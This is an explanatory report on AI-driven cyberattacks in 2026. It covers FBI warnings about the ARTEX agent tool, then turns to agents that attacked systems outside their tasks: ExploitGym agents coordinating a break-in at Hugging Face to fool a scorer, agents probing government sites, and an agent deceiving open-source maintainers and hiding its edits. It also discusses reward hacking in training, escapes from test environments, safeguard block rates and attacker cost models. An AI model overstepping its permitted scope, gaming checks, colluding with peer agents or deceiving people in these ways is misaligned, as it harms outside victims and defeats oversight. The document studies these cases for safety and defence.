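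In its warning of 5 December, the FBI blamed AI directly but did not say how many attacks there had been or identify the victims or culprits. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that campaigns had been under way since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI called them "SI-enabled" because a presidential order tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The phrase does not mean that the attackers had unusually powerful models.

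Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks on federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators that involved automated AI tools. This is stronger evidence than a general warning because CISA had handled the incidents itself, but "numerous" could mean a dozen or several hundred. Skinner also notes that the FBI's warning came weeks after widespread technology failures in the United States, most of which officials attributed to technical problems rather than attacks.

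The FBI's December notice focuses on ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents for penetration testing. Attackers began misusing it within weeks of its release in July, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The FBI first warned about ARTEX on 13 November, and the December notice extended the warning to similar programs. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, while the software automates the work from the first search to the theft of data. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the notice lists 102 internet addresses and other signs of ARTEX, which defenders can check against their own records.

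ARTEX kept spreading after it was removed from GitHub, the code-sharing site, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels between 1 June and 24 November, and 7,596 of them (90 per cent) first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and the count leaves out panels whose owners protected them properly.

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet for security problems, tried to connect such programs to actual attacks. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed copies of 15 programs on 23 November, around 500 more than the day before. Most of the increase came from one program, whose count tripled in a day, so short-term changes in the total are a poor measure of the number of attackers. Between 9 and 23 November, the foundation's honeypots received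 traffic from more than 80 addresses running such programs. That is a small fraction of the 4,200, but it may leave out attackers who run the program on one machine and send the attacks through another.

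## Do AI agents attack systems that nobody told them to attack?

They do. In the largest known case, about 700 OpenAI agents assigned to attack practice software took part in breaking into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Other agents have attacked government websites while looking up statistics, and one tried to trick strangers into running malicious code. Faulty test environments made some of these attacks possible but do not explain why the agents went ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic now partly blame how they trained their models.

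### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving hidden text. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters to measure the models' full abilities, and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents left their test environment and reached the internet.

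According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.

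According to OpenAI's technical report, on 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site and shared them with the other agents. METR mentions only two working credentials. Either way, the agents could log in as legitimate users before exploiting any flaw at Hugging Face. Whoever published that dataset made the same mistake as the bicycle firm's web developer, who pasted a key into a public code repository.

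The agents also found an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login. They took control of it and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not affected.

Finding these two openings took little skill, but the next steps took much more. The agents discovered flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data and used them to run code on 41 production workers, the machines that handle users' datasets. They collected more credentials, copied four private code repositories and downloaded private test data. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to administrative access across several groups of machines. One agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code with a misleading description, but the change never took effect.

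Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why but suspects that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The extent of the damage is therefore weak evidence of how far the agents would have gone with more time.

### Why the agents broke in

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by looking for the test's answers online, but METR found that they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's scorer worked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without exploiting the assigned flaw. They withheld the text because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents then began looking for ways to fool that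 scorer.

OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the text they already had, so they did not need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat.

The two accounts overlap. METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and to find solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely and considers the two motives hard to separate.

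The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack. In Anthropic's July incidents, every agent worked alone, so there was no such peer influence.

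One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (deceiving a person to gain access). METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

METR's conclusions about motives are less certain than its counts of agents and messages. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, which excluded the models' training and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

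### A week without a suspect

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline and made repairs, and OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

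Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them. This match connected the two investigations a week after the attack had ended.

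When someone directs an attack, at least that person knows from the start who is responsible. In this case nobody did at first, because Hugging Face knew it had an intruder but not whose it was, and OpenAI had records of the attack but didn't know there was a victim. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

### Agents with ordinary tasks

The ExploitGym agents had at least been told to attack something, but agents have also attacked systems while doing work unrelated to security. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. After a long search for another solution, it tried and failed to attack an internal service to reach the internet. Five days later, an agent looking for a missing protein database file used a leaked credential to search Hugging Face.

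The research organisation Transluce has found traces of similar behaviour in public records. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that agents sent through a service for checking suspicious web addresses. It identifies attacks in May and June on three sources of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents seemed to be answering look-up questions and turned to basic attacks after ordinary requests failed. They made few attempts at each site, and none appears to have worked.

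The researchers could not see the agents' reasoning, so they used the targets, methods and timing of the requests to infer who was behind them. Cable and colleagues link the attacks on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own, but they do not make that link for the university library. The earliest clear signs of similar activity date from 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried a more elaborate method each time a simpler one failed.

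A week later, the Transluce team published a second set of findings, which also drew on the records of a Portuguese web archive. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department site on 17 June. They appeared to be working on a question from a published test of web research: which of four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying? Answering it requires only eight figures, two for each state. The requests averaged more than two per second over the day, although they may have come from many separate attempts at the question.

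The requests included one rudimentary SQL injection attempt, which failed. Anthropic's research model had also used this kind of attack. The department said it had seen no effect on its services. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI but is weaker evidence than an admission would be.

Cable and colleagues also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, of which 13 contained attacks. They do not firmly attribute these to OpenAI. Agents probed many other US federal and state sites aggressively without attempting to break in. The researchers did not find that agents had obtained non-public information in any of these cases.

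On 23 September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of it until September. Albanese described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Transluce's records show no successful attacks, but they cover only the requests that agents sent through two public services, so they are weak evidence that none took place.

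By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The models may have changed around then, or OpenAI may have looked most closely at those months.

Anthropic published its own broader findings the same month, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had affected real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

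An AI agent can cause trouble for a stranger without the strongest model or any hacking skill. In one of these cases, which involved no break-in, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

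### Attempts to deceive people

AISI's July 2026 test showed that agents could also target the people who maintain a system. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions during 10 of 122 runs. According to AISI, in the most serious case an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

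The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run something malicious. One recipient was suspicious enough to open the code in an isolated environment. AISI had not previously seen an agent attempt social engineering against real people. It found no evidence of lasting harm but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

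The models differed widely. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. But the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort, so 21 per cent is probably a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such an effort by itself.

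### Faulty tests and unclear instructions

Agents attacked outsiders in tests by Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI, though the three organisations handled outside connections differently. Anthropic's agents had an open connection by mistake, which the company blamed on a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Axios reported. AISI gave its agents a connection deliberately, and OpenAI tried to prevent one. A sealed environment would have prevented the attacks in Anthropic's July incidents, but an open connection only helps explain how the agents reached strangers' systems, not why they attacked them.

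Unclear limits explain more of this behaviour. None of Anthropic's prompts listed the systems the agent was allowed to attack, and AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone. Anthropic later tested how much this mattered by replaying Claude Opus 4.7's run with and without small changes. Without changes, the model acted against the real company's site in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding proof that the company was real reduced this only to 67 per cent. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 per cent, and nearly all of those actions only read data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

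Instructions worked less reliably on Mythos 5. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped it in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns after reading it. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a rule stated once at the beginning might have had little effect by the end.

The ExploitGym agents broke clear instructions. According to METR, the prompt told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it.

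### Tasks that cannot be solved

Many ExploitGym tasks may have had no permitted solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. ExploitGym's creators estimate that between 30 and 40 per cent are impossible. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent obtained the hidden text, so an agent could have received credit for an impossible task by using a method that was not permitted.

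Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of this strong association may come from how long the agents worked. An agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task keeps working, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

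Experiments by Anthropic suggest that it also matters whether an agent has an acceptable way to stop. Anthropic's research model readily gave up when the instructions let it do so without penalty. But impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved on tasks they could have solved as intended.

### Training that rewards success by any route

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a reward makes the behaviour behind each success more likely. If the scoring checks only the result, a model that cheats gets the same reward as one that does the work. AI researchers call such cheating reward hacking.

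OpenAI found examples of this in the training of the models involved at Hugging Face. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Another had to publish a post with a specific time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and also received the reward. This kind of probing became more common during at least one of the training runs behind the research model.

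That pattern is suggestive, but it does not show what the model would have done with different training. Anthropic tested this more directly by training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible, then placing it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic reports that this version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, while the ordinary version never did. Every system was simulated and the flaws were deliberately simple, so the experiment tested whether the model would attack more than how well it could. It is still the best evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to attacks on outsiders.

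It is less clear whether this caused Anthropic's own incidents. The company found milder forms of the same faulty reasoning in Mythos 5's training, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. It did find that it had probably made matters worse by releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without certain deliberately impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had also trained a version with these tasks, but employees found the one without them more usable.

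Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave these tasks out. It later took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of them. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model averaged 4.1.

### Anthropic's change of view

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as the reason Claude had attacked. By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both its security and its models' behaviour. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they had pursued the task recklessly. It also said it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

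The change is based partly on a comparison between Mythos 5 and separate copies of itself. Anthropic showed the copies each result from the run on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be real, but during the run Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. For the research model, the equivalent figures during its main period of doubt were 66 and 31 per cent.

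This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not read the earlier part of the run, including the statement that the model had no internet access. A person told the same thing might also reasonably discount some signs that a website was real.

Another experiment supports the September view more strongly. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its malicious package, and added evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45 per cent. If the model had attacked mainly because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

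When the results included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when told they were private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal state hinted at unspoken doubts, but the company considers those results inconclusive.

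The September explanation fits some incidents better than others. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and hardly considered whether it had permission, so its main fault was recklessness. The early Opus 4.6 had no working way to give up, so its case is much closer to the operational failure that Anthropic described in July. Even so, it almost never considered that the machine it attacked might belong to someone unconnected to the exercise.

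### How often other models do the same

Anthropic also built simulations to see how often different models would repeat the behaviour. The first was a capture-the-flag exercise that could not be solved within its permitted limits. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second, the model was given ordinary programming and data tasks that it could not complete without testing or crossing the boundary of its isolated environment. The third was the simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

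| Model | Severe harm in the exercise | Tried to leave its environment | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the first column. Anthropic also describes it as the model most likely to try to leave its environment, but by the company's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to do so. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests, but in the capture-the-flag exercise they caused severe harm somewhat more often than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Newer models have therefore improved on the worst case, but not steadily from one release to the next.

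The models took severely harmful actions only after writing that at least some of what they saw was fake, and in these tests they were right. A model that behaves badly because it has correctly recognised a simulation might behave better on the real internet, but the July incidents show that models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation.

### What the rates leave open about ordinary use

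The figures in the table come from tests in which an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and the tasks had no acceptable solution. Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear permission arise in normal use, so there is no sound way to estimate from these figures, including the 33 per cent, how often Claude attacks strangers when customers use it.

The safeguards on released models would probably reduce such attacks greatly. Anthropic ran its cyberattack filters on the records of its three July incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the software and standing instructions supplied with its products reduced attempts to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Both companies were testing their own safeguards, on tasks that were openly about hacking.

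That matters because a filter can recognise a hacking exercise from its instructions, before the agent acts. When the task is a question about school counsellors, the filter can only catch the attack when the agent attempts it. Another Anthropic safeguard, which reviews an agent's actions one at a time, would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked much like a normal exercise.

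Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its second test gives some reason for caution, because the tasks were ordinary technical work and most of the models still tried to leave their environment in at least 15 per cent of runs. However, the test did not include the safeguards that customers' agents have, and customers' tasks can usually be completed.

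## How does a threat model change when the attacker is an AI agent?

The biggest change is that more victims become worth attacking. Skilled attackers have always been scarce, so they concentrated on victims valuable enough to justify the effort, and most other people faced only crude, automated attacks. AI agents make skilled attacks cheap enough to use on small victims. They also introduce an attacker that few threat models include, an agent that breaks into a system without any person wanting it to.

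### How defenders rank attackers

Security planners usually rank attackers by resources, from amateurs up to leading intelligence agencies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses five categories that RAND introduced in 2024. Each describes the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
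|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
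| OC5 | 1,000 leading experts | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The same group can appear in more than one category. A strong criminal group belongs in OC3 when it spends months on one company, but in OC2 when it attacks whoever it can find. The number of operations falls as the effort per operation rises. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

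Defenders have therefore expected attackers who put more skill and patience into each attack to hit fewer targets. SC Media's *Cheap AI has changed the economics of hacking* describes the old premise that sophisticated attacks require sophisticated attackers, whose scarcity kept attacks slow and expensive. The PaperCut campaign does not fit this expectation, because a single attacker was apparently behind break-ins at 395 organisations.

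RAND's categories still apply, because an operation counts as OC3 if it matches what ten professionals could do, even if one person and some software carried it out. They remain a useful scale of difficulty, but they no longer indicate how many people could mount an operation at each level. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines what would happen if agents could run whole campaigns by themselves. It compares such agents to today's top criminal groups or state-affiliated attackers, roughly OC3 or OC4.

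Less has changed at the bottom of the scale. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attackers in all five categories could use exposed credentials and misconfigurations. They reasoned that these methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They were considering the theft of AI companies' research secrets, but their reasoning applies more widely.

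### Why skilled attackers ignored most people

Many people neglect basic security and come to no harm. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains this by how the cost of an attack grows with the number of targets. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost. For example, sending ten million deceptive emails costs hardly more than sending five million. A non-scalable attack requires individual effort for each target, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of targets.

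Herley wrote an attacker's reward as *N* × *Y* × *V*, where *N* is the number of people attacked, *Y* the share of attacks that succeed and *V* the average gain from each success. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If it only broke even, it also cost $2,800. An attacker who spends an hour on each person, with that time valued at the minimum wage, can attack 386 people for the same amount. To match the spammer's earnings, this attacker has to make about 900,000 times as much per person attacked.

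A better success rate alone cannot make up that difference. In an experiment that Herley cites, personalised messages raised the success rate of phishing from 16 to 72 per cent, a factor of 4.5. The remaining factor of about 200,000 has to come from choosing more valuable victims. This works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are. Wealth is concentrated enough, since fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth. The other 98 per cent are bad targets for an attack that takes individual effort.

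The owner of the bicycle firm believes that skilled intruders have better things to do. Herley reasoned in much the same way, and for a long time the belief was sensible.

Even a patient attacker has trouble finding victims worth attacking. Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives an example in which one target in 10,000 is worthwhile and the attacker must succeed in one attack out of 20. The attacker then needs to find a visible feature about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. Herley compares this with medical screening. After decades of work on telling cases apart, a mammogram is only about 14.5 times as likely to be positive for a woman with cancer as for one without.

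### When a $50 attack pays

The effect of agents is easiest to see for a single victim. An attack is profitable on average when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the amount the attacker can get from the victim and *c* is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a small firm and would get $2,000 if the attack succeeded. The expected gain is $100, so an attack that costs $1,500 in skilled labour loses $1,400 on average, while one that costs $50 makes $50. At the same odds, a successful break-in would have to bring in more than $30,000 to justify the skilled labour, but only more than $1,000 to justify the $50 attack.

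These figures are invented, but $50 is not unrealistically low. In the campaign against online shops, each successful intrusion cost about $50 and each attempt about $5. At $5 an attempt, a victim worth just over $100 would be enough.

Cheaper attacks also make victims easier to find, because the attacker can break even with more failed attempts. If the cost of an attack falls from $1,500 to $50, an attacker who needed one success in 20 attempts now needs only one in 600. The visible feature in Herley's example then has to be only about 17 times as common among worthwhile targets as among other targets, which is close to the ratio a mammogram achieves.

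Tests suggest the real saving could be larger than 30-fold. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) describes a study by Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz, in which agents solved nine of ten challenges modelled on real attacks. Sophisticated challenges cost under $50 in model use, compared with almost $100,000 for human researchers. This comparison probably overstates a criminal's saving, because the agents had clear targets and the higher figure reflects what companies pay legitimate researchers to find flaws.

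Agents can also make some non-scalable attacks scalable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) points out that knowing a dog's name might occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but that learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. According to CivAI's *Before the AI Cybercrime Wave*, attackers can now automate most of this kind of research for pennies. CivAI expects small businesses, charities and local governments to face attacks as sophisticated as those now aimed at large companies.

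The same reasoning applies to obscure software. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, summarises a simple model by Carlini and colleagues in which an exploit is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and developing it. When development is expensive, only widely used programs are worth attacking. As the cost falls, a program with a few hundred users can become worth attacking too, so using software that few others run protects a firm less.

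The value of a victim can fall too. Herley observed that mass production makes stolen goods cheaper, and the price of access to hijacked computers had already dropped as such computers became common. If agents break into many small firms, the resale value of access to those firms will probably fall, making some attacks unprofitable. This affects ransoms less because the victim pays the attacker directly.

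### Nine assumptions about attackers

A threat model covers more than cost. The table compares common assumptions about human attackers with what changes when AI agents carry out the attacks.

| Usual assumption | What agents change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Skill is scarce | People can rent or download much of it | Someone has to build or obtain the system that directs the agents |
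| Attention is limited | One person can run many intrusions at once | People still have to use the results |
| Intrusions take time | Agents choose the next step in seconds | Connections, disks and human victims are no faster |
| Attackers give up | Agents can continue for as long as someone pays | Repeating a failed method rarely helps |
| Coordination is difficult | Agents can share discoveries immediately | Agents still get in one another's way |
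| Valuable victims come first | Small victims can repay an attack | Attackers still need to reach the victim |
| Attackers want something from the victim | Some agents want nothing from it | Directed attacks still have a human purpose |
| Punishment deters attackers | An agent has nothing to lose | People and companies do |
| The culprit intended the attack | Perhaps nobody did | Someone ran the agent |

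### Skill and attention

The best evidence on attackers' skill comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave each account a risk score based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. Users' technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score and accounted for about 8 per cent of its variation. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year studied to 56 per cent in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

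Those scores are Anthropic's own judgments. Most of the users were still preparing attacks rather than running them through Claude, and only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a network.

Some skills still matter. The 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 recognised techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration, meaning how the group's software connected one step of an attack to the next. Building such software takes expertise, but attackers can now download programs like Cairn and ARTEX that do much of this work.

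Attackers' limited attention used to protect almost everyone. In a later article, Herley points out that two billion internet users could not each face a determined attacker. Users would outnumber even two million criminals by 1,000 to one. With agents, the number of simultaneous attacks depends on computing power instead of the number of criminals. In an IAPS report on detecting AI attackers, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect that agents could pursue thousands of targets at once and tailor the attack to each.

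The human operator can still become a bottleneck. In Anthropic's main example from the espionage campaign, the operator spent two to ten minutes on work that took the agent hours. At that rate, one person could supervise 48 to 240 such operations in an eight-hour day. The PaperCut attacker went faster by leaving individual break-ins to the agents. The lone operator from Taiwan got more output from 12 agents than one person could easily read.

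### Speed, persistence and coordination

Agents save the most time where a human attacker would have been thinking or sleeping. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) explains that agents can do little about other delays. Scanning is already automatic, deceptive emails work only when someone reads them, and a disk encrypts at the same speed whether a person or an AI gives the command. Attackers also often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

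Planning an attack on a well-defended target can take people months, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to shorten that time greatly. GPT-6 Astra broke a well-protected browser with 41 hours of work, which supports that expectation. Defenders also have less time after a flaw becomes public. Attackers now start scanning for newly announced flaws within minutes, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank.

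Persistence matters only if later attempts differ from earlier ones. When one copy of a worm fails against a particular target, the other copies usually fail too. Lohn considers what would happen if agents were creative enough to make each attempt independent. If a system has *n* layers of defence and each fails against a given attempt with probability *q*, one attempt gets through every layer with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>, and at least one of *N* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup>.

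In Lohn's example, ten layers of defence each fail 43 per cent of the time, and five attempts have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A million independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. But with 25 layers of the same quality, the chance that any of the million succeeds is below 1 in 1,000. Two and a half times as many layers therefore offset a 200,000-fold increase in attempts. Persistence is most dangerous to victims with few layers, such as the bicycle firm, whose open database has none.

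An attacker that learns which methods work needs far fewer attempts. If two layers of defence each fail 2 per cent of the time, an attacker that must beat both in a single attempt needs 2,500 tries on average. One that can reuse a method that works against one layer fails about 98 times on average before beating both.

Real agents probably fall somewhere between worms and independent attackers. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 ended at the same company, and the OpenHands system broke into the same machine in the same way each time it lost its connection. A thousand copies of one model may therefore amount to far fewer than a thousand different attackers. Agents do tend to keep trying, though; OpenAI found that the models involved in the Hugging Face incident rarely gave up on a task.

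That incident is also the best evidence on coordination. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, describes how agents divided the attack into eight streams of work, with one agent assigning tasks to others to avoid duplicated effort. Some agents joined after others set them deadlines of a few minutes. The agents shared credentials on a message board that any of them could read, whereas human criminals have reasons to distrust one another and keep discoveries to themselves. But some agents' work interfered with that of others.

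### Small targets with a large combined value

An attacker may also target many small victims for their combined value. Each US water utility, for example, serves a fairly small area, so disrupting one would hardly justify weeks of skilled work. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose analysis the Center for AI Safety cites, argues that AI agents make these utilities more attractive targets because agents could attack many of them at once.

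More than 100 US water facilities suffered cyberattacks in July 2026, including 30 in Minnesota. It is unclear how many involved AI, but CISA warned in August that hackers were using AI-generated code against components common in such facilities.

A threat model for a small utility therefore has to cover what an attacker could gain from hundreds of similar utilities. The same applies to the bicycle firm if thousands of other shops run the software it uses. Attackers can now add either one to a larger campaign with little extra effort, even though neither has become more valuable by itself.

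### An attacker that wants nothing from its victim

The inequality *p* × *V* > *c* does not describe attacks that nobody asked the agent to carry out well. The agent attacks a system because it thinks the system will help it finish its task, so the victim's money may be irrelevant. The cost doesn't restrain the agent in the usual way either, because someone else pays for the computing.

An AI agent may attack a system because it has mistaken that system for part of its task, so owners cannot predict an attack by asking who would want their data. Small organizations are not protected by their size, and wealth does not necessarily attract an attack.

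The limits on this attacker differ from those on a criminal and include the agent's instructions, the developer's safeguards, the computing budget and whether the agent has an acceptable way to stop. A notice that access is not permitted would stop few criminals, but it can help with an agent, as it did in most of Anthropic's replays with Opus 4.7.

How much weight to give this attacker is hard to judge. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier caused by impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in July and August 2026 all occurred in tests with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, not in ordinary commercial use. But the agents that attacked public statistics sites seemed to be answering simple questions.

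There is also at least one reported case involving an ordinary user. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia who asked an agent only to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, though the harm was minor.

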